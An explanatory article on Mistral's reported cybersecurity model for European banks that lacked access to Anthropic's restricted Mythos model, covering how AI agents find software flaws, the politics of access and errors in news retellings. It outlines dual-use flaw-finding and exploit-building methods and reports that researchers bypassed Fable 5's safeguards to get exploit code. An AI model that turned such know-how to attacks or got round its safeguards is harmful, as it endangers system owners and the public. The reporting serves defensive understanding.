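# Mistral's cybersecurity AI model for European banks without access to Anthropic's Mythos

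## How AI finds software flaws, and why banks wanted Mythos

In May 2026 Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that the French company Mistral AI was talking to European banks about an artificial intelligence (AI) model for finding security flaws in software. The article, which also ran in The Star as *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access*, described the model as Mistral's answer to Mythos, a system that the American company Anthropic had announced in April and offered only to selected organisations, few of them European. On 29 October 2026 Mistral released Large 4, a general-purpose model, and promoted it for finding and fixing security flaws, according to CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*. The same day the security firm Orange Cyberdefense announced early access to a variant tuned for security work, in a statement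 that AFP reported on Boursorama. Either model may be the one Mistral discussed with the banks, but this is an inference from their timing and purpose.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use to do something the owner did not permit. An exploit is working code, or a sequence of steps, that uses the flaw. A proof of concept is weaker than an exploit. It shows that someone can reach or reproduce a bug, but not that an attacker could do harm with it, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* by the Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026).

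A patch is a change to the software that removes a flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's developers do not yet know about, so no patch exists. NIST, the American standards institute, uses the term *zero day attack* for an attack through such a flaw. Once the developers publish a patch, the flaw becomes an "N-day". It is then publicly known, but attackers can still use it on every machine that has not been patched.

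An AI model consists largely of parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training. Users can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, while a closed model runs only on infrastructure its developer controls or authorises. According to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*, many Chinese models are open-weight and the top American ones tend to be closed. The supplier of a closed model can withdraw it or train it to refuse certain security tasks. Once a bank or a criminal has downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can recall it. After such a model is released, "it's impossible to contain access", Mistral's vice president of science, Pierre Stock, told reporters in October.

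### How an AI agent searches for a flaw

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can open files, run commands, read the results and choose the next step. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's researchers when the company announced Mythos, describes in detail how such an agent searches for software flaws. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container, a sealed environment with no internet connection, and gave the agent a paragraph that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. Working alone, the agent read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to test the guess, adding debugging tools where they helped. It repeated this as often as necessary, then reported either that it had found no bug or that it had found one, with a proof of concept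 and instructions for reproducing it.

A large program has thousands of files, so the researchers divided up the work. They had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants rates 1, while one that handles logins or interprets raw data from the internet might rate 5. Agents then started with the highest-rated files, each on a different file, which kept hundreds of copies of the model from finding the same bug. A final agent read each report and judged whether the bug was real and important. Human specialists checked the most severe findings before Anthropic reported them to the software's maintainers.

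A small invented example shows the steps. Suppose a bank's routine for transferring money takes a sender, a recipient and an amount. It checks that the sender's balance is at least as large as the amount, subtracts the amount from the sender and adds it to the recipient. An agent reading this code could notice that nothing requires the amount to be greater than zero. It could then hypothesize that a negative amount would move money from the recipient to the sender.

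To test it, the agent starts a copy of the program with two dummy accounts holding €100 each, and requests a transfer of minus €50. The balance check passes, because 100 is more than minus 50. Subtracting minus 50 leaves the sender with €150, and the recipient drops to €50. The fault is real, but it may be harmless, since the bank's app might reject negative amounts before they reach the routine. The agent therefore looks for other ways in and finds, say, that payment files from corporate customers reach the routine overnight without passing through the app. It can now report the line of code, the input, the resulting balances and the route. It proposes that the routine itself should reject any amount of zero or less, applies that change to the copy, and checks that the negative transfer now fails and that ordinary payments still go through.

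Repairing a flaw is a separate skill from finding it. In its announcement of Large 4, Mistral describes a test that combines the two, in which a model must reproduce a real vulnerability in open-source software and then patch it.

Older tools would probably have missed the payment flaw. A conventional vulnerability scanner compares the software and settings on a machine with a list of published flaws, or searches code for patterns that have caused trouble before. The disclosure guide from CERT/CC, a security coordination centre, accordingly distinguishes scanning from discovering new flaws. Nobody has published the flaw in the bank's own code, and no single line of the routine looks wrong.

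Fuzzing, another established method, does find new flaws. A fuzzer feeds a program millions of random inputs and watches for crashes. It would miss the flaw in the payment routine, which does its arithmetic correctly and pays out the money without crashing. Carlini and colleagues call this kind of fault a logic bug, a gap between what the code does and what its designers meant it to do, and report that Mythos could reliably distinguish the two. Fuzzers can also miss faults that do cause crashes, if the trigger is unusual enough. Mythos found a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed. The bug appeared only when a single frame contained 65,536 slices, and real video uses a handful.

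Logic bugs, however, are harder to confirm than memory errors. When a program misuses memory, an automatic checker can verify the error almost perfectly, so false reports are rare. No such checker can determine whether a payment rule matches the bank's intentions. Partly for this reason, Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors. They also withheld the details of the logic flaws they had found in web applications because nobody had patched them yet. The public evidence in April 2026 was therefore stronger for operating systems, browsers and similar software than for the kind of business software that banks write for themselves.

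### Why one tool serves attacker and defender

An attacker could follow the same steps as the defender in the payment example up to confirming the fault, then write an exploit instead of a patch. Anthropic did not specifically train Mythos for either job. According to Carlini and colleagues, both abilities came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and the changes that made the model better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them. If that is right, a developer cannot easily build a strong coding model that is unable to write exploits.

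Patches also help attackers, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos the public identifiers of known Linux flaws and the code changes that fixed them, and the model built working exploits without further help. This had typically taken a skilled researcher days or weeks per bug. Leaving a patch uninstalled for a month is much riskier if an attacker needs only a day to build an exploit from it.

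Defenders have their own advantages, since they hold the source code and can search new software before anyone else sees it. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run. They compare the models to fuzzers, which raised the same fears when they appeared and are now a routine part of defence. They concede that attackers could benefit more in the short term if AI companies release these models carelessly. The forecast comes from a company that sells them, and it assumes that defenders can fix flaws about as fast as they find them.

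### What Anthropic announced in April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, along with a programme for sharing it with defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described Mythos as a general-purpose model that could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The company said Mythos had already found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

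One of them had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used in firewalls and other critical equipment. When two computers exchange data over TCP, the protocol that carries much internet traffic, the receiver can report which stretches of data have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. According to Carlini and colleagues, its code, like the payment routine, checked only one limit, testing whether the end of a reported stretch was plausible but not the start.

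By itself the omission did no harm, but Mythos connected it to a second fault. If one report both removed the only gap on the list and called for a new one, the system would try to write to a place in memory that no longer existed, and crash. To trigger this, the start of the stretch had to lie below one point and above a higher one. That was possible because OpenBSD compared positions using numbers that wrap around, like an old car's odometer, so a start value about two billion places away passed both tests. Anyone able to connect to such a machine could crash it remotely. The roughly one thousand runs that turned up this bug and several dozen other findings cost under $20,000. The successful run cost under $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

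Outsiders could check that bug because a patch was already available, but they could not check most of the others. At the time of the announcement, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, and Anthropic kept the rest secret so as not to help attackers. For some of these, Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that let the company prove later that it held a given document on that date. They acknowledge that a hash does not prove anything about the document's contents. The examples were solid, but in April the figure of "thousands" rested on Anthropic's word and a sample reviewed by its contractors.

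Anthropic explained in several documents why it held Mythos back. In its *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, the company wrote that it had decided against general release largely because of the model's cybersecurity skills, which could speed up attacks if everyone had them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, did not require this decision, so it was a judgement that management could revise. In May, Cheng and colleagues wrote that they worried less about the model's ability to find complex flaws than about its ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine them into a complete one.

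Carlini and colleagues wanted to give the owners of the most important systems a head start on repairs before similar models became widely available. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic would not release Mythos publicly until it had safeguards for the most dangerous capabilities. Roughly 50 organisations received access at first, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners that Anthropic named. Anthropic has since widened access in stages.

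### Why this mattered to banks

Cheng and colleagues predicted in May 2026 that models as capable as Mythos would become widely available within six to twelve months. In the meantime, a bank without access would still benefit from some of the Glasswing partners' work. If a partner found a flaw in Linux, for example, every Linux user would get the patch. But no partner was going to search a European bank's own payment code, so any flaws in it would still be there when attackers got comparable tools, unless the bank fixed them first.

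Banks also find it unusually hard to repair systems quickly, partly because some are very old. The worst cases are what the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022) calls "legacy ICT systems". The regulation, known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act or DORA, sets technology-risk rules for financial firms. It defines a legacy system as one at the end of its life that is "not suitable for upgrades or fixes, for technological or commercial reasons", as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions*. If an AI model finds a flaw in such a system, there may be no patch and nobody left to write one. The bank can isolate the system or replace it, and replacement can take years. Carlini and colleagues advise owners of critical legacy software to plan for this case now.

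Banks also depend on one another's systems and on outside technology companies, often the same ones. The European Systemic Risk Board warned in a 2020 report that these connections could themselves be a systemic vulnerability, according to a recital to DORA (copy at Springlex, 2022). Lawmakers extended DORA to critical suppliers such as cloud platforms and data analytics services (European Parliament summary, 2022). A bank could search every line of its own code and still be open to attack through a supplier's product, which it may have no right or means to inspect.

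Finally, a bank cannot safely install a fix the moment it arrives. A faulty change to a payment system can stop payments just as an attack can, so staff test the change on a copy, check the connected systems and wait for a suitable time to switch over. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) sets out the tools, methods and policies that financial firms must use to manage this kind of technology risk. Carlini and colleagues recommend automatic updates wherever possible and much shorter patch cycles, which is good advice for office laptops but hard to follow for a core banking system. Finding flaws early helps an organisation more when it is slow to repair them, which largely explains why banks wanted Mythos, although finding more flaws also means having more patches to test.

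Banks without Mythos still had other tools. Carlini and colleagues urged defenders to start with generally available models, and reported that one of these, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked. According to one of Bloomberg's sources, Mistral had been helping its banking customers use AI to find security flaws before Anthropic released Mythos. The work with banks that Bloomberg described in May was partly an attempt to turn this service into an off-the-shelf product.

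### Mistral

Arthur Mensch, formerly of Google's DeepMind, founded Paris-based Mistral in 2023 with former Meta researchers Timothée Lacroix and Guillaume Lample, according to The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026). The company has long published model weights. In December 2025, Mistral (2025) released its Mistral 3 family, including the 675-billion-parameter Mistral Large 3, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets others use, modify and redistribute the models, including commercially. Mistral charges for access to the models on its own platform and for adapting them to a customer's needs.

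Mistral's valuation has risen rapidly. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion in a round led by the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML, according to Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025). A year later it raised another €3 billion at more than €21 billion in a round led by Samsung, according to Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026). Both valuations include the new money, so the 2026 investors valued the company at about €18 billion before their investment. Mistral is still much smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI.

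Techzine's *Mistral raises 3 billion, Samsung leads round* reports that more than 125 large enterprises use Mistral's technology. Bloomberg named HSBC and BNP Paribas among Mistral's financial clients. Tech.eu lists the Belgian bank Belfius and BNP Paribas's corporate and investment banking arm among the existing investors who took part in the 2026 round. BNP Paribas is therefore both a customer and a part-owner of Mistral, so it has a financial interest in Mistral's sales to other banks.

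## What was reported and said in May 2026

Nearly everything publicly known about the talks between Mistral and the banks comes from one Bloomberg article. PYMNTS's *Mistral Plans Cybersecurity Tool for Banks Cut off From Mythos* dates that article to Wednesday 13 May 2026. The Dutch news agency ANP and the payments site The Paypers also covered the talks, but they relied on Bloomberg and so don't independently confirm its report. Two public events, a parliamentary hearing on 12 May and a press conference on 26 May, provide a partial check.

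### Bloomberg's report of 13 May

Several unnamed people told Bloomberg, whose full report ran in The Star, that Mistral had been developing an AI model focused on cybersecurity and had discussed it with the European banking sector. They also said it was not clear when the model would be released. They asked for anonymity because the information was private. Bloomberg did not say how many people there were or who employed them, so it is unclear whether they worked for Mistral, which had a product to promote, or for a bank that had heard the pitch.

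The article's opening sentence, that Mistral is "in discussions with European banks about deploying" the model, is a little stronger than the claims credited to the sources. Talks with the "banking sector" could include a trade association, and a company can discuss a model long before anyone plans to deploy it. Perhaps the journalist was only shortening the sources' claims. But Bloomberg named no bank in the talks and reported no contract, trial or price, so the talks could have been anything from a first sales meeting to a late negotiation.

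Bloomberg cited only one person for the claim that Mistral was turning its earlier work for banks into an off-the-shelf version. It called this version a "product", but had used the word "model" when citing the group, and the two may differ. The search process that Anthropic's researchers described needs a good deal besides a model, and a company could package the rest around a general-purpose model it already had. Bloomberg's sources may have meant such a package, a newly trained model or both, and they gave no name, size or test result to link it firmly to the models Mistral released in October.

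Other parts of the article are the reporters' own judgement. They called the model Mistral's "answer" to Mythos and thought the company would probably pitch it as a lower-risk, homegrown option. That was a reasonable guess, since Mistral's chief executive had made a similar argument publicly the day before. But none of the sources described the model as lower-risk, and the reporters added that nobody could yet tell how it would compare with Mythos. Mistral declined to comment.

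### Mensch at the National Assembly

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, testified under oath on 12 May to a parliamentary inquiry into France's dependence on foreign digital technology. Readers can check Bloomberg's quotations against the official transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026). Philippe Latombe, who chairs the inquiry, asked whether Mensch had been able to try Mythos and whether it was as powerful as people claimed.

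Mensch did not say whether he had tried it. He replied that one of Mistral's American competitors was very good at "marketing de la peur", or marketing through fear. He said that for six months every developer's models had been getting steadily and predictably better at finding flaws and proposing exploits. He added that another American company and some Chinese companies had models that did exactly the same.

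Bloomberg reported that Mensch had called the discussions around Mythos "fear-mongering", but in the transcript he accepts that models have these abilities and objects to one company presenting them as its own special achievement. He is disputing Anthropic's lead, and banks could still have a serious problem even if he is right. If many developers had such models, attackers might get one sooner.

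According to Bloomberg, Mensch said that technology from Mistral and from other American and Chinese firms could already detect vulnerabilities. In the transcript, he made a much bolder claim, that Mistral's models could find all the vulnerabilities that people had cited as Mythos discoveries. He offered no test results, and the members of parliament did not ask for any.

There is reason to be cautious about this, because Anthropic had kept most of Mythos's findings secret. Mensch can only have been speaking of the published ones, and a published flaw is far easier to find again. For example, a model that is given the OpenBSD file with the 27-year-old bug and asked what is wrong with it doesn't have to pick that file out of thousands, and the question implies that there is something to find. A fairer test would use the whole unpatched program, give no hints, and count false alarms as well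 as hits. Mensch did not say which kind of test, if any, Mistral had run.

He claimed only that Mistral's own models could find vulnerabilities. Even if he was right, Mythos could still have been much better at writing exploits, the ability that worried Anthropic's researchers more.

In his most widely quoted remark, Mensch told the inquiry that France could not contemplate having Mythos scan its military's code, because it could never undo the resulting dependence. He was speaking about the state, and called cybersecurity a *régalien* matter, meaning a core function of government. Bloomberg quoted the remark in an article about banks, but Mensch did not extend the argument to them.

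Some of Mensch's testimony does support Bloomberg's sources. He said that Mistral was working with its clients on these security problems, which fits the single source's account of earlier work with banks, although he did not specify which clients. He also said that Mistral employs annotators with doctorates, whose work includes solving security problems in a collection of code. In another training method he described, an agent changes some code and Mistral runs the result in a test environment to check whether it works. This is on-the-record evidence that Mistral was training models on security tasks in May. It does not show that the training was for a separate cybersecurity model, because a developer would want the same training for any good coding model.

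An off-the-shelf product would also fit the business Mensch described. Mistral builds applications with its clients, many of them large companies, and installs its software on their own computers for a licence fee, with services on top. That work takes skilled staff, and Mistral had about 1,000 employees. A standard product would let it serve banks that it could not send engineers to, though this is an inference and Mensch announced no such product.

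Mensch spoke under oath, but he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's model. Mistral was aiming for €1 billion in revenue by the end of the year, and he urged lawmakers to steer public spending towards European AI suppliers.

### The press conference of 26 May

Two weeks later, BNP Paribas and Mistral held a press conference in Paris about their partnership. Marc Camus, the bank's chief information officer, played down the question of who could use Mythos. He said "there are other models from other firms", according to PYMNTS's *BNP Paribas and Mistral Team to Prep for Mythos-Related Threats*.

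Camus was more concerned about repairs. "The game changer is the speed at which we have to address vulnerabilities," he said. He also cited their scale, since AI found so many at once. In a Reuters story carried by CNA, Mathieu Rosemain reported that security teams now had to process and fix large numbers of flaws in parallel. Anthropic had made a similar point a few days earlier, saying that Mythos had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software and that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them. If Camus was right, a European substitute for Mythos would solve only part of a bank's problem, unless it was also good at sorting and repairing the flaws it found.

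His remarks were consistent with the bank's position. In a 19 May statement on cybersecurity, BNP Paribas (2026) wrote that Mythos accelerated an existing trend, for defenders and potentially for attackers, and was no "strategic disruption" for its defences. The bank said that it monitored newly published flaws and ranked them by threat, regularly assessed its systems and code, and was working to install patches faster. The statement did not mention Mistral. Banks have good reason to sound calm in such statements, so this is weak evidence of how worried its security staff were.

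Reporters also asked Mistral about Mythos. Corentin Petit, the company's global head of solutions, answered that Mistral would "optimise on benchmarks that matter for our customers in the industry" and that more details would come later. He was talking about regulated industries such as banking. His answer suggests that Mistral did not mean to compete with Mythos on the benchmark tests Anthropic chose. Petit did not say that a cybersecurity model existed. His answer could also hint at an unannounced product, but company representatives often promise more details later when they don't want to answer a question.

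### What the BNP Paribas partnership covers

BNP's Global Markets division began experimenting with Mistral's models in September 2023, about five months after Mistral was founded. The bank extended the work to the wider group in February 2024. That July, BNP Paribas (2024) announced a multi-year agreement giving all its business lines access to Mistral's current and future commercial models. The bank was using the models in customer support, sales and IT, among other areas, and valued being able to run them on computers it controlled.

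BNP Paribas announced a three-year renewal with Mistral at the May press conference, but the deal was signed in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *BNP Paribas works with Mistral on a European answer to Anthropic’s Mythos*. Latest News' *BNP Paribas Extends Mistral AI Partnership With Three Year Deal* reported it that same month. Anthropic did not announce Mythos until April, so that announcement cannot have been the reason for the renewal, though BNP Paribas and Mistral may have added security work afterwards.

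In its release of 26 May, BNP Paribas (2026) extended the partnership from access to models to Mistral's software, other "solutions" and joint research. It set out three groups of priority uses:

- searching internal documents, extracting data and supporting financial analysis
- sensitive processes run on-premises, such as "know your customer" checks, in which a bank verifies who its clients are and what risks they carry
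- assistants for customers and employees, including one that had reached more than a million clients of its online bank, Hello bank!

The list does not include finding software flaws or any other kind of cyber defence. The closest mention is a sentence about research projects and "specialised models" for "specific business and risk management needs". In a bank, risk management can include cyber risk, but it more often means bad loans, market losses or fraud. LeMagIT's *BNP Paribas prolonge son contrat avec Mistral AI* reported that Mistral's researchers would help train specialised models for risk analysis, and discussed this alongside customer checks and fraud detection. It mentioned two trials of customer checks at Fortis, BNP's Belgian business, but did not mention searching code for flaws.

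The renewal does not visibly cover cybersecurity, but it doesn't exclude it. The 2024 agreement included future commercial models. If the renewal kept that term, BNP might be able to use a Mistral security model without negotiating a new contract. The bank was also free to use other suppliers. It described its approach as "multi-model", with Mistral supplying models for selected uses. LeMagIT lists IBM, Oracle, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Amazon's AWS among its computing suppliers.

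### Whether BNP Paribas was helping to build the model

Accounts of the press conference differ on this point. Rosemain described BNP's efforts to strengthen its defences and, separately, its uses of Mistral, which included compliance work at Fortis and document extraction, equity research and knowledge searches at the investment bank. None of these uses was a joint cybersecurity project. heise online's *European answer to Mythos* said outright that the partners had announced nothing concrete about working together on cybersecurity.

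Bloomberg's report of the same day went further, but outlets differed in how strongly they relayed its claims. PYMNTS credited Bloomberg with the news that BNP was working with partners including Mistral to prepare for threats from models like Mythos. It then described Mistral's talks with banks about its own model as a separate matter. The Bulgarian outlet Banker began similarly, reporting that BNP was working with Mistral "and other partners" (Banker's *BNP Paribas си партнира с Mistral за защита срещу киберзаплахите* (2026)).

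The Next Web reported that BNP was one of several European institutions helping Mistral *develop* the model. This is a considerably stronger claim, and it isn't clear that it came from Bloomberg. The Next Web cited Bloomberg for its opening sentence, which said BNP and Mistral were preparing for a new kind of security tool, but gave no source for the next sentence, about developing the model. The writer may have merged Bloomberg's two reports, one about a model under discussion with banks and the other about BNP preparing for threats with Mistral's help. Clubic's *Bientôt un Claude Mythos "made in France"* also presented the joint development as fact, but it follows The Next Web's account so closely that it adds little evidence.

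The May evidence supports the claim that BNP was preparing for AI-driven attacks and that Mistral was one of its partners in this. BNP could also have been helping to develop the model, though the evidence doesn't establish that. Trying an early model on its own code and telling Mistral which alarms were false would have served both purposes, and this would have been easy to arrange because Mistral's engineers were already working inside BNP's teams. The Next Web also described BNP as putting "balance-sheet weight" behind the project, but neither company had announced any funding for a security model, and LeMagIT noted that even the value of the renewal was undisclosed.

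The heise online article contains a similar slip. According to the summary under the headline, Mistral had reportedly developed the model and was testing it with BNP. The body of the article mentions only talks about deployment, with BNP reportedly among the banks involved.

### Claims that retellings added

Several outlets reported the renewal itself as a cybersecurity deal. Retail Banker International included "custom security tools" in the partnership's plans, which BNP's release does not mention. The phrase may be a garbled version of the "bespoke solutions" that a Mistral executive praised in the release. Banker wrote that the partnership's new phase moved the focus directly to cybersecurity, which seems inconsistent with BNP's list of priorities. Cryptoast wrote in *BNP Paribas s'allie à Mistral AI pour bâtir une alternative souveraine* that the bank was strengthening the partnership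 because it had no access to Mythos, but noted further down that the deal dates from February, well before Mythos became a topic.

Later coverage added named participants to the talks in much the same way. Two days after Bloomberg's first report, Tech Jacks Solutions' *Mistral Pitches "Sovereign" AI Security to European Banks* listed HSBC and BNP Paribas among the banks in discussions with Mistral and said Bloomberg had confirmed this. Bloomberg had mentioned the two banks only in its last sentence, as examples of Mistral's financial clients. HSBC had signed a general partnership on generative AI with Mistral the previous December, according to Retail Banker International, so it belonged on a list of clients whether or not it had ever discussed a security model. ANP, working from the same Bloomberg report, correctly named both banks as customers and attributed the claim about the standard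 product to one source.

Tech Jacks Solutions also gave the model a working name, "Mistral Cyber", and said it was in private preview with European banks. Neither detail is in Bloomberg's text. The site warned readers not to rely on Mensch's appearance at the National Assembly because it had not been independently confirmed, although the appearance was one of the few parts of the story with an official record.

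*Mistral's European Bank Cybersecurity AI Negotiations Advance*, published by Tech Jacks Solutions on 18 May, called the requirements of BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, the "key driver" of the model, citing Bloomberg "via The Paypers". Bloomberg's report did not mention BaFin. The Paypers retold that report and added background at the end, where it gave BaFin as an example of a regulator concerned about AI-driven cyber risk and noted that it had recently announced a new division for IT inspections. The Tech Jacks Solutions article did caution that the detail came from a single chain of sources.

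The Paypers attributed the information about an off-the-shelf product to "people familiar with the matter", but Bloomberg had cited only one person. Tech Jacks Solutions then treated The Paypers' article as new information and concluded that the negotiations had moved beyond the initial pitch. The Paypers had reported no new meeting, bank or contract, only what Bloomberg had published on 13 May.

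## Who in Europe could use Mythos and its American rivals

Bloomberg's May article in The Star described European institutions as "largely locked out" of Mythos. "Institutions" could mean banks or public authorities, and their situations differed. "Access" is vague too. An organisation can run Mythos itself, or it can use a security product that runs Mythos in the background and returns only a list of flaws. The rules for both changed several times in 2026:

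| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic opens Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations |
| 7–12 May | OpenAI starts a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber and offers it to EU bodies and European companies |
| 13 May | Three Japanese banks reportedly have Mythos |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 more partners in over 15 countries |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from the new Mythos 5, and Anthropic switches it off for everyone |
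| 26–30 June | The US government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations, then lifts the controls |
| 14 July | Anthropic says that it has begun supplying Mythos 5 outside the US |
| 21 August | Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code through a separate product |
| 10 September | The European Commission confirms that the EU's cybersecurity agency has Mythos 5 |
| November | Security teams can apply for Mythos 5.2 |

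### The first partners

At launch, Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview to eleven outside partners, most of them technology companies, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The partners were to use it for defensive work. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens, but promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

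JPMorganChase was the only bank that Anthropic named as having access to Mythos, but a source told Reuters that Bank of America had also been in the programme from the start (*Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say*, 21 April). Three days later, Starling Insights' *Banks Scramble to Access Mythos AI* (2026) added Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citigroup to the reported users. It also cited Reuters as reporting that senior banking and regulatory sources in Europe knew of no European financial institution with access.

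European banks had reason to think they would be next. Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe, said in a television interview on 16 April that British financial institutions would get Mythos "in the next week", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Reuters' sources expected European banks to get access within days or weeks, after checks that the rollout was secure. "Denied" is therefore a slightly misleading word for what happened to the banks that spring, since Anthropic apparently meant to give some of them access and then didn't.

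German bankers disagreed about limiting access to Mythos. Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, wanted all institutions to have it to keep competition fair. Christian Sewing, Deutsche Bank's chief executive, said everyone was trying to get access but that "it's right that access is limited for now", according to techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*.

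According to a Semafor article on 13 May, three Japanese banks had reportedly received Mythos after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. If so, banks outside the United States were not automatically excluded. The timing suggests that access had become a matter for governments, though the meeting may not have been the reason the banks received the model.

### Who decided

In April, Anthropic appeared to be making the decision, as part of its plan to give defenders a head start. By May there were signs that the US government was involved. According to iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model*, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said that Anthropic was willing to share Mythos with British banks on a trial basis, but that this had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the US administration". Bailey was in a good position to know, but he prefaced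 the remark with "I think" and did not say what the administration had done.

On 19 May, Payment Expert (2026) reported that the US government had intervened on national security grounds after weeks of talks between Anthropic and European banks, and that JPMorgan Chase and Apple had then received permission to use the model. This order of events can't be right, because Anthropic had named both companies as partners on 7 April, before those weeks of talks. The government may still have intervened, but the article is weak evidence that it did.

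Anthropic acknowledged a US government role on 2 June, writing in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations after several weeks of close work with the government and others. It did not say whether the government had approved or rejected anyone. To join, each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements and have code on which a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A company that supplies software to thousands of others can meet this test more easily than a bank that writes code for itself.

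On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to its partners and Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, to the general public. Fable 5 was of limited use to banks that wanted to find vulnerabilities, because its safeguards blocked many such requests and passed them to an older model. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed that AI companies now helped decide which defenders could use the strongest tools.

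Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern.

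The dispute was about Fable 5's safeguards, not European banks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic said that weaker models could do the same, but it still trained a new filter, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. This account comes from Anthropic, which was subject to the order, and the government's reasoning is not public in comparable detail.

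American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. The US government approved a group of them on 26 June, and Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that the group had about 100 members. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign partners still had to wait for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was continuing to "coordinate with the government" on their access. The government therefore kept some influence over foreign access after the formal ban ended, though Anthropic didn't say whether the government could still veto a particular bank.

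### EU institutions

The European Commission wanted public authorities to have access to Mythos, and European banks and companies to be able to test their defences with it, according to Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow*. In late May, The Next Web described the talks with Anthropic as stalled and reported that Spanish officials had publicly called them deadlocked.

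After a meeting in San Francisco on 29 May, Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA would be the first EU agency to get the model. But a source told Agence Europe that the two sides still had to agree on how to keep the access secure. They were also negotiating how far Anthropic could see into EU systems when European bodies used Mythos, according to a Financial Times report relayed in heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. The American export ban then complicated matters further.

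A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had finally got Mythos 5 and was testing it. He also confirmed that the agency would not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute, which had tested the original Mythos early on, did not get 5.1 either, a source told Bloomberg. ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

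ENISA can learn what Mythos can do and warn others, but its access does not extend to banks. The Commission plans a secure platform where operators of critical infrastructure can test AI models for cyber defence. But participants will have to bring their own access keys, so a bank that Anthropic has not given access could not use Mythos there.

In its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in July, the European Commission accepted that safety could justify restricting models such as Mythos, but complained that providers often did not make clear who qualified for access or how they decided. It plans a "blueprint" of access criteria, due in the last quarter of 2026, which is also meant to cover what the EU should do if a supplier or a foreign government withdraws a model. The blueprint will be guidance and will not oblige Anthropic to give anyone access.

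### Banks in the euro area, Britain and Switzerland

No euro-area bank is publicly known to have had direct access to Mythos, in May or since. The June expansion might have included one. The new partners came from France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands and Belgium, among other countries, according to a Financial Times source cited in TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. But Anthropic did not publish their names. It singled out power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which had been poorly represented among the first partners, and did not mention banking.

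When S&P Global asked large European banks about Mythos, Deutsche Bank would not comment on "individual suppliers or specific AI models". Such silence is weak evidence of whether a bank has access, because banks have good reason not to tell attackers which tools they use or lack.

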